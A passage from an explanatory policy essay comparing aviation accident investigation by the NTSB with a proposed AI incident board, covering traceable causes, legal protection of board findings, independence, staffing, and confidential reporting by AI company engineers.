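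A traceable cause is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Investigators traced the MAX crashes to one sensor and one piece of software, and Boeing could then change the software to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once. Good logs might record exactly what A's agent did in each hospital, but not necessarily why, and A might have no fix except more training and more tests. Even finding the responsible company can be difficult, because an agent has no equivalent of an aircraft's registration number. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.

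A government could supply some of the other conditions by law. Hoefer notes that a candid report on an AI incident would help anyone suing the developer, since it might show what engineers knew and when. Congress could keep an AI board's conclusions out of damages suits, as it did for the NTSB's. It could also make the board independent. President Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, modeled on the NTSB but without the power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A president can't abolish the NTSB so easily, because it exists by statute.

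An AI board would also need experts. The NTSB is investigating more than 1,000 transport accidents and incidents in the United States. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. It handles this caseload partly because airlines and manufacturers lend it specialists for investigations. Investigators of the hospital disaster would probably need specialists from company B, who would understand A's methods better than most officials could. A would be very reluctant to let them in.

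Confidential reporting may be the hardest part to copy. Pilots have a reason to report their mistakes to NASA, because doing so can protect them from having their licences suspended by the FAA. Engineers at an AI company have no such licence. They risk being fired, or sued for revealing confidential information, and a regulator's promise not to penalise them would prevent neither. Congress would have to protect them from their employers, as the 2020 act did for employees of aircraft manufacturers. Otherwise, the board would learn about A's near misses mainly when A chose to report them.
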